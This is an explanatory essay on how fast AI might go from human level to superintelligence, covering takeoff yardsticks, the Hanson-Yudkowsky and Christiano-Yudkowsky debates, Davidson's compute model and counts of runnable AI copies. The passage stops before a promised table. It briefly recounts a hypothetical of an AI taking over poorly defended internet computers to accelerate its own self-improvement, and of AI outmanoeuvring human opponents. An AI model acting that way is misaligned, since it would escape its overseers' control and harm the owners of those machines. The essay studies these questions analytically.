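# Hard or soft takeoff after human-level AI: copies, bottlenecks and the cost of caution

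## What takeoff means and how its speed is measured

AI takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled human professional. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Researchers' guesses about how long the transition would take range from days to decades.

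The case for a short takeoff starts from how easily software can be copied. Raising and educating another engineer takes more than twenty years, but a developer with one AI engineer can make more by copying a file, as long as it has chips to run them on. If each copy also works faster than a person and never sleeps, the developer would have the equivalent of an enormous research staff soon after the first human-level AI. Some of the copies would work on improving AI, which would make later copies more capable and speed up further improvement, leading to superintelligence within months or less.

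One argument against a hard takeoff is that progress needs more than research labour. Large models take weeks or months to train, and experiments use up scarce computing power. Data from the physical world arrives only as fast as physical processes allow, and a chip factory takes years to build. Managers, regulators and customers deliberate at human speed. If any of these limits progress, a vast staff of AI copies would spend much of its time waiting.

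A hard takeoff lasts days to months, and a soft takeoff lasts years to decades. Writers often call these "fast" and "slow" takeoffs, but they draw the line between the two in different places and sometimes measure different things.

### Training, running and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train it, a developer repeatedly feeds data through the model while a program adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. Running the trained model uses these numbers, without changing them, to answer a question or carry out a task. A copy is one running instance of a trained model, working on its own task. The developer pays for training once and for running the model each time, and the chips that trained a model can later run many copies of it at once. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes an extreme case called "hardware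 overhang", in which the world already has enough chips to run many powerful systems before anyone has the software, so many more can run soon after the first.

Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. "Compute" is the informal word for the processing power and hardware that supply those operations (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson put the largest training run of the time at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. His median guess for training a human-level AI with 2020 methods was 10³⁶ FLOP, about 300 billion times as much.

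Nobody expects to buy all of that in chips, because methods improve. Davidson therefore uses "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the operations, effective compute has doubled. In his illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. The distinction matters for takeoff because copies of an AI can improve software from inside a data centre, whereas more chips have to be manufactured.

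### Three yardsticks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate much of its vocabulary, measured takeoff as the time between a machine reaching human level and becoming radically superintelligent. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he called a takeoff of minutes to days fast, one of months or years moderate, and one of decades or centuries slow. The glossary of the online forum LessWrong also classifies takeoff by duration, but it calls anything from minutes to months hard, and years or decades soft. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the boundary in about the same place. LessWrong's definitions therefore split Bostrom's moderate range, making a six-month takeoff hard and a five-year one soft.

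Clock time is easy to understand but hard to apply, because takeoff may have no clear start or end. AI systems have uneven abilities, and one that still fails at some ordinary office task may already beat every human at another, so there may be no particular day on which AI "reaches human level". In Bostrom's account, a machine first matches all of human civilisation and only later reaches "strong superintelligence", and either point could reasonably count as the end of takeoff.

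Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by historical standards. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes 19% annual growth, which the world economy has never come near.

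A reply in the discussion under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* works out what the test requires, using a simple model in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of a unit, so the total has grown from 1.01 to 2. With a little ordinary human growth, that completes a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling begins, and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output. The total has then grown by only about 50% over the preceding four years, and the takeoff counts as fast. The dividing line in this model is therefore AI output growing by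 a factor of three a year. In real economies, humans and AI systems will partly need each other, which slows growth.

Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's work includes some. "Readily" means that firms would profit from switching and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there is also enough compute to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires. Davidson decided against using economic growth as the measure because AI abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks kept them from showing up in the statistics.

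He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. Starting at 5% might catch a single success such as driverless cars, and by 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition. He calculates that 20% of spending on labour is about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to pay for labour.

Much of the period that Davidson measures comes before Bostrom starts measuring. Davidson chose it because he thinks the larger disagreement is about how long it will take to get from weak but hugely useful AI to human-level AI. His best guess is three years, followed by less than a year to reach superintelligence. His forecast therefore implies a takeoff lasting years by his own measure but only months by Bostrom's.

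### One invented timeline

Suppose that on 1 January 2030 AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. World output grows by 5% a year for two years, then by 20% a year from 2032 through 2035 as firms adopt the new systems. On 1 January 2036 a laboratory finishes an AI that can do all cognitive tasks at human level, with enough chips to run it everywhere. Within ten days, its copies build a superintelligence. Output grows by 50% in 2036 and doubles in 2037.

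In another version of the story, the machines are the same, but the managers distrust them and leave them unused until 2037. Output grows by 3% a year through 2036 and then doubles in a single year.

| Yardstick | Firms adopt AI as it improves | Firms wait until 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence | 10 days: fast | 10 days: fast |
| World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Yes, 2032 to 2035: slow | No: fast |
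| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 6 years | 6 years |

The middle row changes even though the AI stays the same. Daniel Kokotajlo makes this objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that world output responds to AI with a lag, and that people mainly want to know when they will lose the power to steer events, which could happen years before growth picks up. He draws a parallel with European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on its ancient trend and did not accelerate much until around 1850.

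He also imagines the reverse of the impatient economy. A government devotes the country's computing centres to one project and gets a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to outmanoeuvre its opponents but far too expensive to transform industry, so the decisive events happen quickly even though economic output still meets Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

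Kokotajlo's objection seems right, but his own replacement (how much warning, risk awareness and diversity of systems the world has in the crucial period) is much harder to measure than output, which has official statistics. Surveys also show that experts can place AI's ability to do work and its actual use decades apart. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour 2116.

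### Duration, jumps and start dates

How long takeoff lasts is separate from whether progress jumps. A jump is a break with the previous trend, such as a system that suddenly reasons well about everything after years of handling only narrow tasks. CeSIA treats continuity as a measure of surprise. If abilities double in a year, then in a month, then in a week, takeoff may be over very soon and still follow a predictable curve. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but so steep that nobody would want to ski down it. A slow takeoff could also contain jumps, with long flat stretches between them.

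People confuse the two questions because the best-known advocates of a fast takeoff also expected a jump. According to the table in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most associated with hard takeoff, both expect an intelligence explosion. They disagree about whether one project will suddenly pull ahead of everyone else and whether weaker AI will have changed the world beforehand.

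A third question is when takeoff starts, which forecasters call "timelines". A person can believe that human-level AI is forty years off and that superintelligence would follow within a week. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explicitly forecasts only timelines, the years until AI takes over AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both timelines and takeoff, with the full automation of coding as one milestone and superintelligence as a later one.

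The start date and duration of takeoff influence each other. In Davidson's model, if human-level AI is easy to build, it comes sooner and the takeoff is shorter. The gap in effective compute between useful AI and human-level AI is then smaller, and developers still use only a small fraction of the world's chips for their largest training runs, so they can close much of the gap by using a larger share.

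### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

The idea of an explosive takeoff dates back to 1965, when Irving John Good, a statistician at Oxford, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

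His argument gives a reason for the process to start but little reason to expect any particular speed. Each machine might design a better successor but take longer to do so than the machine before it.

Bostrom's formula has a place for that worry. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort a given gain costs. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes it as an equation:

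dI/dt = O / R

Bostrom splits the effort to improve an AI into two parts, O = αI + β, where β is the work of outside researchers and αI is the AI's own contribution, which rises with its intelligence I. His "crossover" is the point where the AI's part becomes larger. The reading guide uses Google search as an example of an ordinary tool that is far from this point. If Google made its search 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its staff's time, so its next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast.

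Past crossover, what happens depends on R. Say that the first doubling of intelligence takes a year.

- If R stays constant, every later doubling also takes a year. This is exponential growth.
- If R doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that four. Growth is only linear, and Benthall argues that no explosion occurs.
- If R halves whenever intelligence doubles, the doublings take a year, six months, three months and so on. However many there are, the total stays below two years, until some physical limit ends the series.

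Benthall thinks that rising recalcitrance is likely, since a system will find the easy improvements first. He adds that software cannot improve on perfect accuracy or run faster than its hardware allows, and that it must get new data from outside. These are real limits on how far a takeoff can go, but they don't determine how long it takes to reach them if the first human-level AI starts far below. He also writes that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, which seems unfair, because according to the guide, Bostrom expects diminishing returns to set in eventually for emulated human brains, though he thinks they will come late.

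The formula cannot settle that bet, because intelligence, optimization power and recalcitrance have no agreed units, but it helps sort the disputes. The number of copies, their speed and the share of them working on AI all raise O, though less than proportionally if many workers get in each other's way. Scarce compute for experiments holds O down however many copies there are. Long training runs, missing data and the growing difficulty of finding good ideas raise R, as does research judgement if machines are slow to learn it. Once software gains run short, further growth in O depends on chip factories. Weaker AI systems affect the starting point, since they may use up the easy improvements before human-level AI exists. Caution also lowers O, because a developer that holds a model back for safety tests loses some of its optimization power until the tests end, while a rival that skips them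 does not.

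## Whether weaker AI systems make the transition gradual

The argument from copies compares AI research done by people with AI research done by a vast staff of AI copies. The difference is largest if almost no useful AI exists beforehand. Suppose two laboratories each gain 90,000 AI engineers on the day human-level AI arrives. One had only 1,000 human engineers, so its workforce grows 91-fold. The other had 1,000 human engineers and weaker AI systems doing the work of another 9,000, so its workforce grows only tenfold. Researchers have argued since 2008 about which laboratory the real world will resemble.

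### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

The dispute began on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky then shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Dai and Crowley date their main exchange to late 2008 and a second, live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital to June 2011. Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean an AI improving itself so fast that no one else can keep up.

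He expected a jump partly because of human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have similar brain anatomy, yet only humans do science. If a few changes to a primate brain had such large effects, a few changes to an AI design might too, and a mediocre system could become formidable without spending years at intermediate levels. In 2008 he called this only light evidence, because the few million years since the two lineages split left time for many separate adaptations.

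Yudkowsky's other argument was about self-improvement. Evolution can build a better amoeba without getting better at evolving, and science taught people to test their ideas without giving them better brains. In both cases, he argued, whatever does the improving stays almost the same while its products get better. An AI that could redesign itself would be different, because every improvement could make it better at finding the next one. The gains would also stay within the project that owned the AI. That project would not need to trade ideas with the rest of the world, so it could pull ahead of everyone else.

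A soft takeoff is possible whether each doubling of an AI's ability takes slightly more or slightly less time than the one before. Yudkowsky argued, in a passage that *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reproduces, that a soft takeoff would need diminishing returns of just the right strength, and he concluded that self-improvement would either die out quickly or explode. But suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each later doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, ten doublings take about 14 years. If each takes 7% less time, they still take a little over seven years. Self-improvement would eventually explode in the second case, but people would live through a soft takeoff first.

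### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson replied with economic history, in which he counted three great accelerations so far: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. If Yudkowsky were right that the biggest accelerations come from changes to whatever does the improving, the human brain should have mattered far more than farming or industry, and writing and science should explain much of the rest. But Hanson found the three accelerations similar in size. He argued that writing could not have caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote was of little use to farmers. Farming came from people slowly learning about plants and animals until they knew enough to stay in one place. He guessed that networks of specialists mattered most for industry, and that these had to wait for a large, dense economy.

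Hanson expected AI to follow the same pattern, with many modest innovations spread over many firms that buy from and learn from each other. He doubted that one firm could pull away by using its own tools to improve its tools, a case he called "UberTool". He added that the ability to rewrite oneself does not bring the wisdom to make useful changes. A post supporting him on the economics site Econlib says superintelligence would come gradually and in many places, without a dramatic advantage for whoever was first. Hanson still thought growth could be fast, and extrapolated from the earlier accelerations to an economy that might double every month.

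Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had read too much into his theory. He wanted to measure how fast a process finds better designs, and population and output are poor measures of that. For example, if wolves evolve to hunt better but eat more, there may end up being fewer wolves. Farming mattered in his account because it multiplied the number of human brains about a hundredfold and fed specialists, who later invented writing.

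Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to speed things up if similar changes in the past weren't clearly linked to accelerations. The question seems fair. Yudkowsky could reply that no past process has rewritten itself completely, but then history can't provide much evidence for his forecast either.

### The slightly worse version

Christiano made a simpler argument for gradual change in 2018. Most things people want to build have a slightly worse version that is easier to build. If many people are trying, someone will finish the worse version first, and if it is nearly as good, people will use it.

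For AI, this means that the first system to do a job as well as a skilled human will have a predecessor that did it a little worse, more slowly or with more supervision. The predecessor will be just as easy to copy, so by the time human-level AI arrives, many copies of weaker systems will already be doing research, as in the laboratory with 9,000 AI workers. Christiano also argued that a project that can raise a given sum for an AI able to take over the world could have raised half as much six months earlier for one that would merely transform it, and earned enormous profits in the meantime.

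He also had an answer to the chimpanzee example. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful at engineering, so it is unsurprising that they are useless at it. Once evolution happened to favour general intelligence, usefulness rose quickly from a low level because it had not been selected for before. AI developers look for usefulness from the start, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain.

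Some technologies have jumped all the same. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares three:

- Guns improved gradually, from weapons inferior to crossbows, through arquebuses and muskets, to rifles.
- Powered flight came suddenly, mostly because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row.
- Nuclear weapons came suddenly because of physics, since a chain reaction does not run at all until every part is in place.

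The research group AI Impacts looked for sharp breaks in 38 technological trends and found large, robust ones in ten. It had picked trends that seemed likely to contain breaks, so ten in 38 overstates how common they are. AI now attracts far too much money and talent to resemble powered flight in 1903. A sudden jump in AI would more likely require something in intelligence that works like a chain reaction.

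### Yudkowsky's answer in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section, and the two then argued directly. Yudkowsky granted that every powerful AI will have a slightly worse predecessor, but denied that the predecessor has to matter. He argued that the first nuclear pile to go critical, in Chicago, was almost critical an hour earlier but produced very little power, and that no company with 95% of Amazon's ideas is worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

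He also thought institutions would keep weaker AI from changing much. If a system can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients hardly benefit, because trials and approvals take most of the time. He expected world output to stay close to its old trend until an AI was powerful enough to bypass such obstacles.

Christiano wrote that an AI mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to nuclear chain reactions, where a small difference in design can decide whether the reaction grows or dies out. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to almost none over 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, or 0.2% more, they grow to about 22 million.

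The analogy leaves out the human researchers, who are already improving AI at a good pace. In Bostrom's terms, β is already large while αI is still small. An AI that could barely sustain its own improvement would add little to the progress humans were already making. Christiano argued in the exchange that AI overtakes human researchers when it is contributing about as much as they are, so its own rate of improvement at that moment should be comparable to theirs. He imagined AI that doubles the speed of the whole field, then doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that.

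The argument about institutions applies more to hospitals than to AI laboratories. A developer can use its own coding system without getting a regulator's approval or persuading customers. Weaker systems could therefore transform AI research while the wider economy changed slowly.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post, puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about a third. Weaker AI systems make progress gradual only if people use them, and Christiano told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

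### Compute overhang as a source of jumps

A compute overhang, meaning chips that AI developers do not yet use, could cause a jump much as unused AI could. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make its planned improvements to itself. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or rents more machines. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, the improvements would take five years instead of fifty, and each one it finished would speed up the rest.

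The possible size of such a jump depends on what share of the world's AI chips the largest training run already uses. If the share is one ten-thousandth, a developer that gains control of all the chips can make the next run 10,000 times as large, but if it is a tenth, the next run can be only ten times as large, and further growth has to wait for chip factories. Davidson, in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, estimated that the share could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and he expected that factor to shrink to between 10 and 100 by 2030. Developers have bought chips very quickly since then, so the factor has presumably already fallen.

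Some overhang will remain as long as companies use many chips to serve customers, because they could quickly move those chips to research. A pause in AI development could also build up a new overhang. But weaker AI can use spare chips by spending more computation on each problem. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks this approach could reduce the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. A developer with idle chips would then get some of the benefits of human-level AI early, which would spread out the transition.

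### Davidson's compute-centric model

Christiano's argument implies that weaker AI will speed up research, but doesn't establish by how much. Davidson tried to calculate the effect by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the gap in effective compute between an AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and one that can perform all of them. His best guess is that this gap is a factor of 10,000, though he considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

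He admits that the evidence for this number is weak. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which gives a factor of about 100,000. Comparing human brains gives a much smaller factor. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average, so by a very large extrapolation, a brain ten times as large would gain about 120 points. That would put the gap at a factor of 10 to 100 in training compute. Firms also find it hard to automate half of a job, so AI may do little of the economy's work until it is close to being able to do all of it.

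The speed comes from three things that multiply: better algorithms, more computing power per dollar, and more spending on the largest training run. In the model, spending surges when the world "wakes up" to AI, at about the point where AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. The share of the world's chips used in the largest run then triples every year until it reaches a cap.

AI systems take over research tasks one by one. Once they can do half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles research output. The AI systems can also do their half far more thoroughly than people did, though the human half limits how much that helps. With Davidson's best guess for this bottleneck, automating a fraction *x* of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating a fifth of the tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating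 three quarters by 4 to 64. Research therefore speeds up a great deal before any AI can do all of it.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Rising human investment only, rough version | 8 |
| Rising human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI also does research, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with random inputs | 3 |

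Automation by weaker AI cuts the time from 12 years to 5. The median of the random runs is below 5 years, partly because they allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work. A tenth of the runs finish in under 0.8 years, and another tenth take more than 12.5.

The most important input to Davidson's model is the compute needed to train human-level AI. When he lowered his median estimate of this compute by a factor of about 100,000, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. He ranks the size of the gap next, followed by the efficiency lost when more researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research. He also assumes that enough compute would produce human-level AI using known kinds of methods, and that ability rises smoothly with research. The model does not include data.

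He adjusted the results by hand to allow for what the model omits. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under a year, mostly to account for a possible sudden jump in ability, and lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general because of delays in using AI and gathering data. His median stayed at three years.

These figures date from 2023, and at least one of the model's starting conditions is out of date. Davidson discarded random runs in which AI could already automate more than 5% of research and development, because in 2023 it plainly could not. AI systems now write so much code that a new run would probably have to drop that condition. Newer models, such as those from METR and the AI Futures Project, no longer start from the point at which AI can do a fifth of all the work in the economy.

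### Whose predictions have held up

Selective quotation can easily make either side of this debate look good. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* tries to avoid this by scoring both men on a single document, the collected text of their debate.

Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson in predicting how general AI systems would be. He complained in 2021 that Hanson had expected separate systems for separate fields, and that GPT-3, a language model able to attempt almost any written task, had proved Hanson wrong. That complaint is stronger now that the same general models write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. Hanson's view of who would build these models has held up better. Large companies have made the progress with enormous amounts of hardware and a long series of improvements, many of them borrowed from each other. Several of these companies sell models of similar ability, and so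 far no small project has pulled away from the rest of the world.

Christiano's forecast about weaker AI has held up best. He predicted in 2021 that there would be "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, and that they would greatly speed up programming long before anything more dramatic happened. At the time, he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, was useful. By 2026 its successors were doing a large share of the programming at the companies that build AI, though none of them could replace a skilled professional in everything. The simplest form of the argument from copies is therefore out of date, because it assumes that weaker AI is not already doing much of this work when human-level AI arrives.

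Christiano expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Output is not yet growing fast enough to double in four years, and his prediction is still open. Slow growth in 2026 is no evidence against Yudkowsky, who expected output to look ordinary until very late. It isn't much evidence against Christiano either, because his four-year doubling may not have started yet.

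### Gradual progress and a takeoff of months

Even if Christiano is right about everything before human-level AI, the final step could be quick. In Davidson's random runs, the median doubling times shrink steadily as full automation approaches:

| Years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | Software efficiency doubles every | World output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
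| 5 | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Davidson points out that the output figures are too high because the model includes no delays in putting AI to work. The software column, which matters more here, contains no jump, yet a year before full automation, software efficiency is doubling about every ten weeks.

He uses similar reasoning to forecast superintelligence within a year of human-level AI. When he wrote, human researchers were doubling software efficiency about once a year. Human-level AI would provide more than ten times as much research labour, and the copies would not sleep, so he expects the next doubling to take a month or less. If every later doubling also took a month, software would be about 1,000 times as efficient after ten months, with no break in the trend in any single month.

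Weaker AI therefore has two opposite effects on the argument from copies. It makes the arrival of human-level AI a smaller event, as in the laboratory whose workforce grew only tenfold. But it also means research is already moving quickly when human-level AI arrives, so a smaller increase in the workforce may be enough for a takeoff lasting months.

Weaker AI could still lengthen takeoff if it found most of the easy software improvements first. Davidson concedes that progress may have become much harder by then, and that experiments or training runs lasting months could slow it. He also makes an exception for the case where human-level AI needs very little training compute, less than about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. It could then arrive while the world has too few chips to run enough copies to speed up research much.

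## How many copies could run, and how fast

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so except in the case Davidson describes, the developer of the first human-level AI should be able to run a great many copies on the chips that trained it.

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training it processes trillions of them. One copy writing ten tokens per second nonstop would need about 3,200 years to write a trillion. Each token also takes about three times as much arithmetic in training as when the model is simply running, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the model.

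### Karnofsky's division

In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, used this difference to estimate how many copies could run. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and that one copy doing a person's work would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 320 million years

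The computing power used for training could therefore run about 320 million copies for a year. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. In Karnofsky's estimate, the copies also run without a break. A person works perhaps 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 320 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time employees.

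He took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute a human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. He chose values that fit human-level AI arriving early, around 2036, and notes that Cotra's central estimates would give more copies.

The computing power used for training could instead run copies of the model for a combined 320 million years of work, so the number that could run at once depends on how long training took. If training took a year, the same chips could run 320 million copies at once. If a larger set of chips did the same training in three months, it could run four times as many.

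No developer has trained a model with close to 10³⁰ FLOP. Inputs nearer to the models of 2026 are 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for training, 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and ten tokens per second for a copy that keeps up with a person. These figures are illustrative and don't describe a particular model.

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹ × 10) = 2.5 × 10¹⁴ seconds ≈ 8 million years

The training run is 2,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's, but each copy needs a fiftieth of the computation to run, so the population of copies is only 40 times smaller.

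Larger training runs do not always allow more copies, because they often produce larger models that need more computation to run. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the largest runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by early 2027 and produce a model with about ten trillion active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses for each token. A model needs about two operations per active parameter for every token it writes. With 40 times as much training computation but 100 times as much computation per token, the same division gives about 3 million copies instead of 8 million.

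Other published counts are similar in size. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, quotes an estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing ten words per second. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed.

The weakest input in these calculations is the pace of ten tokens or words per second. Nobody writes that fast, so the figure is a guess about how fast people think. A model might need many more tokens to do a person's work, or fewer, and the number of human equivalents would fall or rise in proportion.

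### Trading speed for number

Karnofsky's division counts only arithmetic, but chips that run a model spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. For each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the copy's record of the text it has handled so far (the KV cache) from memory. The rate at which a chip can read, its memory bandwidth, therefore limits how fast a copy can work.

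Developers ease this limit by batching. If a chip serves 400 copies together, it reads the parameters once to write one token for each copy. But each copy has its own record, which takes up memory and takes time to read. Adding copies therefore raises the chip's total output while slowing each copy down, until the memory is full.

Dean's example uses 1,000 chips of a kind he expects a leading company to design for itself in 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory and can read 720 TB per second. The model occupies 5 TB.

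- To get the most copies, the company puts a whole model on every chip and fills another 11 TB with the records of 440 copies. The chip reads all 16 TB for each round of tokens, so it completes 45 rounds per second. Across the 1,000 chips, 440,000 copies write 45 tokens per second each.
- To get the most speed, the company spreads one model over ten chips, which serve only ten copies between them. Together the ten chips read 7,200 TB per second, and each round requires only 5.3 TB, so a copy writes about 1,350 tokens per second. The company then has 1,000 copies in all.

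The fast copies run 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many of them, so the same chips produce about a fifteenth as many tokens. Output would be even lower if the connections between the chips were too slow.

Dean's example may overstate the number of copies because it assumes that each keeps an average of only 20,000 tokens of text in its record. An agent (a copy that works through a long task by itself) may need ten times as many. Each chip would then hold 44 copies instead of 440, unless engineers find ways to compress the records. In 2026, the research institute Epoch AI warned in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that a shortage of computing power was probably near if trends continued, particularly for agents that handle long texts.

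Specialised chips can run copies much faster, but they are expensive. Cerebras, an American company, makes a chip out of an entire silicon wafer. By Dean's figures, it reads memory about 5,800 times as fast as Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and costs $2 million to $3 million, against about $40,000 for the H100. Each wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, so storing the 5 TB model would take at least 114 of them, at a cost of more than $200 million, and each copy's record would need additional memory. Smaller models suit such chips better, and Dean expects the best model to shrink to a fifth of its size during 2027 as developers learn to get the same ability from fewer parameters.

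### AI 2027's copies and Anthropic's agents

Dean wrote his forecast to support *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed in early 2027. Dean's forecast for the first quarter of that year is 300,000 copies at about 20 times human speed. Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 6 million people in both cases.

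OpenBrain could run many more copies than this. In Dean's forecast, it uses only about 6% of its computing power to run them, because running more would leave too little to test their ideas. The rest goes to training, experiments, producing data and serving customers. Karnofsky's division assumes that a developer would use all of its training chips to run copies, which is unlikely. But a developer also has more chips than its largest training run uses. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research and development compute.

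The closest real-world figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, the company reported in September 2026 that its staff had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any given moment in August. That is about a seventh of OpenBrain's 200,000. Anthropic would have to double its number of agents roughly every eleven weeks to match the scenario by March 2027.

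The two figures count different things, though. OpenBrain's copies write code better than the best human programmers, whereas Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. The published count also doesn't show how fast each agent works, and a person may start several agents for parts of one job. The number of copies in *AI 2027* now looks realistic, but the scenario's assumption about how capable each copy would be is bolder.

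Estimates based on global chip supply give a similar range. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using frontier models (the most capable of their time), or billions using efficient open models. No single developer would have all of that, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses outside the frontier labs. If one company had 15% to 20% of the total, as Dean expects of the leaders by the end of 2027, and used 6% of its share for research agents, it could run 300,000 to 2 million of them. Dean's quarterly forecasts for 2027 rise from 300,000 copies to 600,000, which is toward the bottom of that range.

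### From copies to effective labour

Two hundred thousand researchers do not produce 200 times as much as one thousand. Some of them will duplicate each other's work, others will wait for results that a colleague has yet to finish, and all of them will spend time finding out what the rest are doing. Economists allow for this with an exponent, the parallelisation penalty λ:

effective labour = speed × copies^λ

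If λ is 1, there is no penalty, and doubling the number of workers doubles their output. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many workers to double the output. The exponent doesn't apply to speed, because making workers faster doesn't add people to coordinate.

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain 200 times as many workers as a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers, each working 30 times as fast. With no penalty, that is 6,000 times as much effective labour. With λ at 0.5, the 200-fold increase in workers counts as only about a 14-fold increase, and the total is about 420 times. The table compares this with Dean's figures, taking ten tokens per second as human speed in the last two rows.

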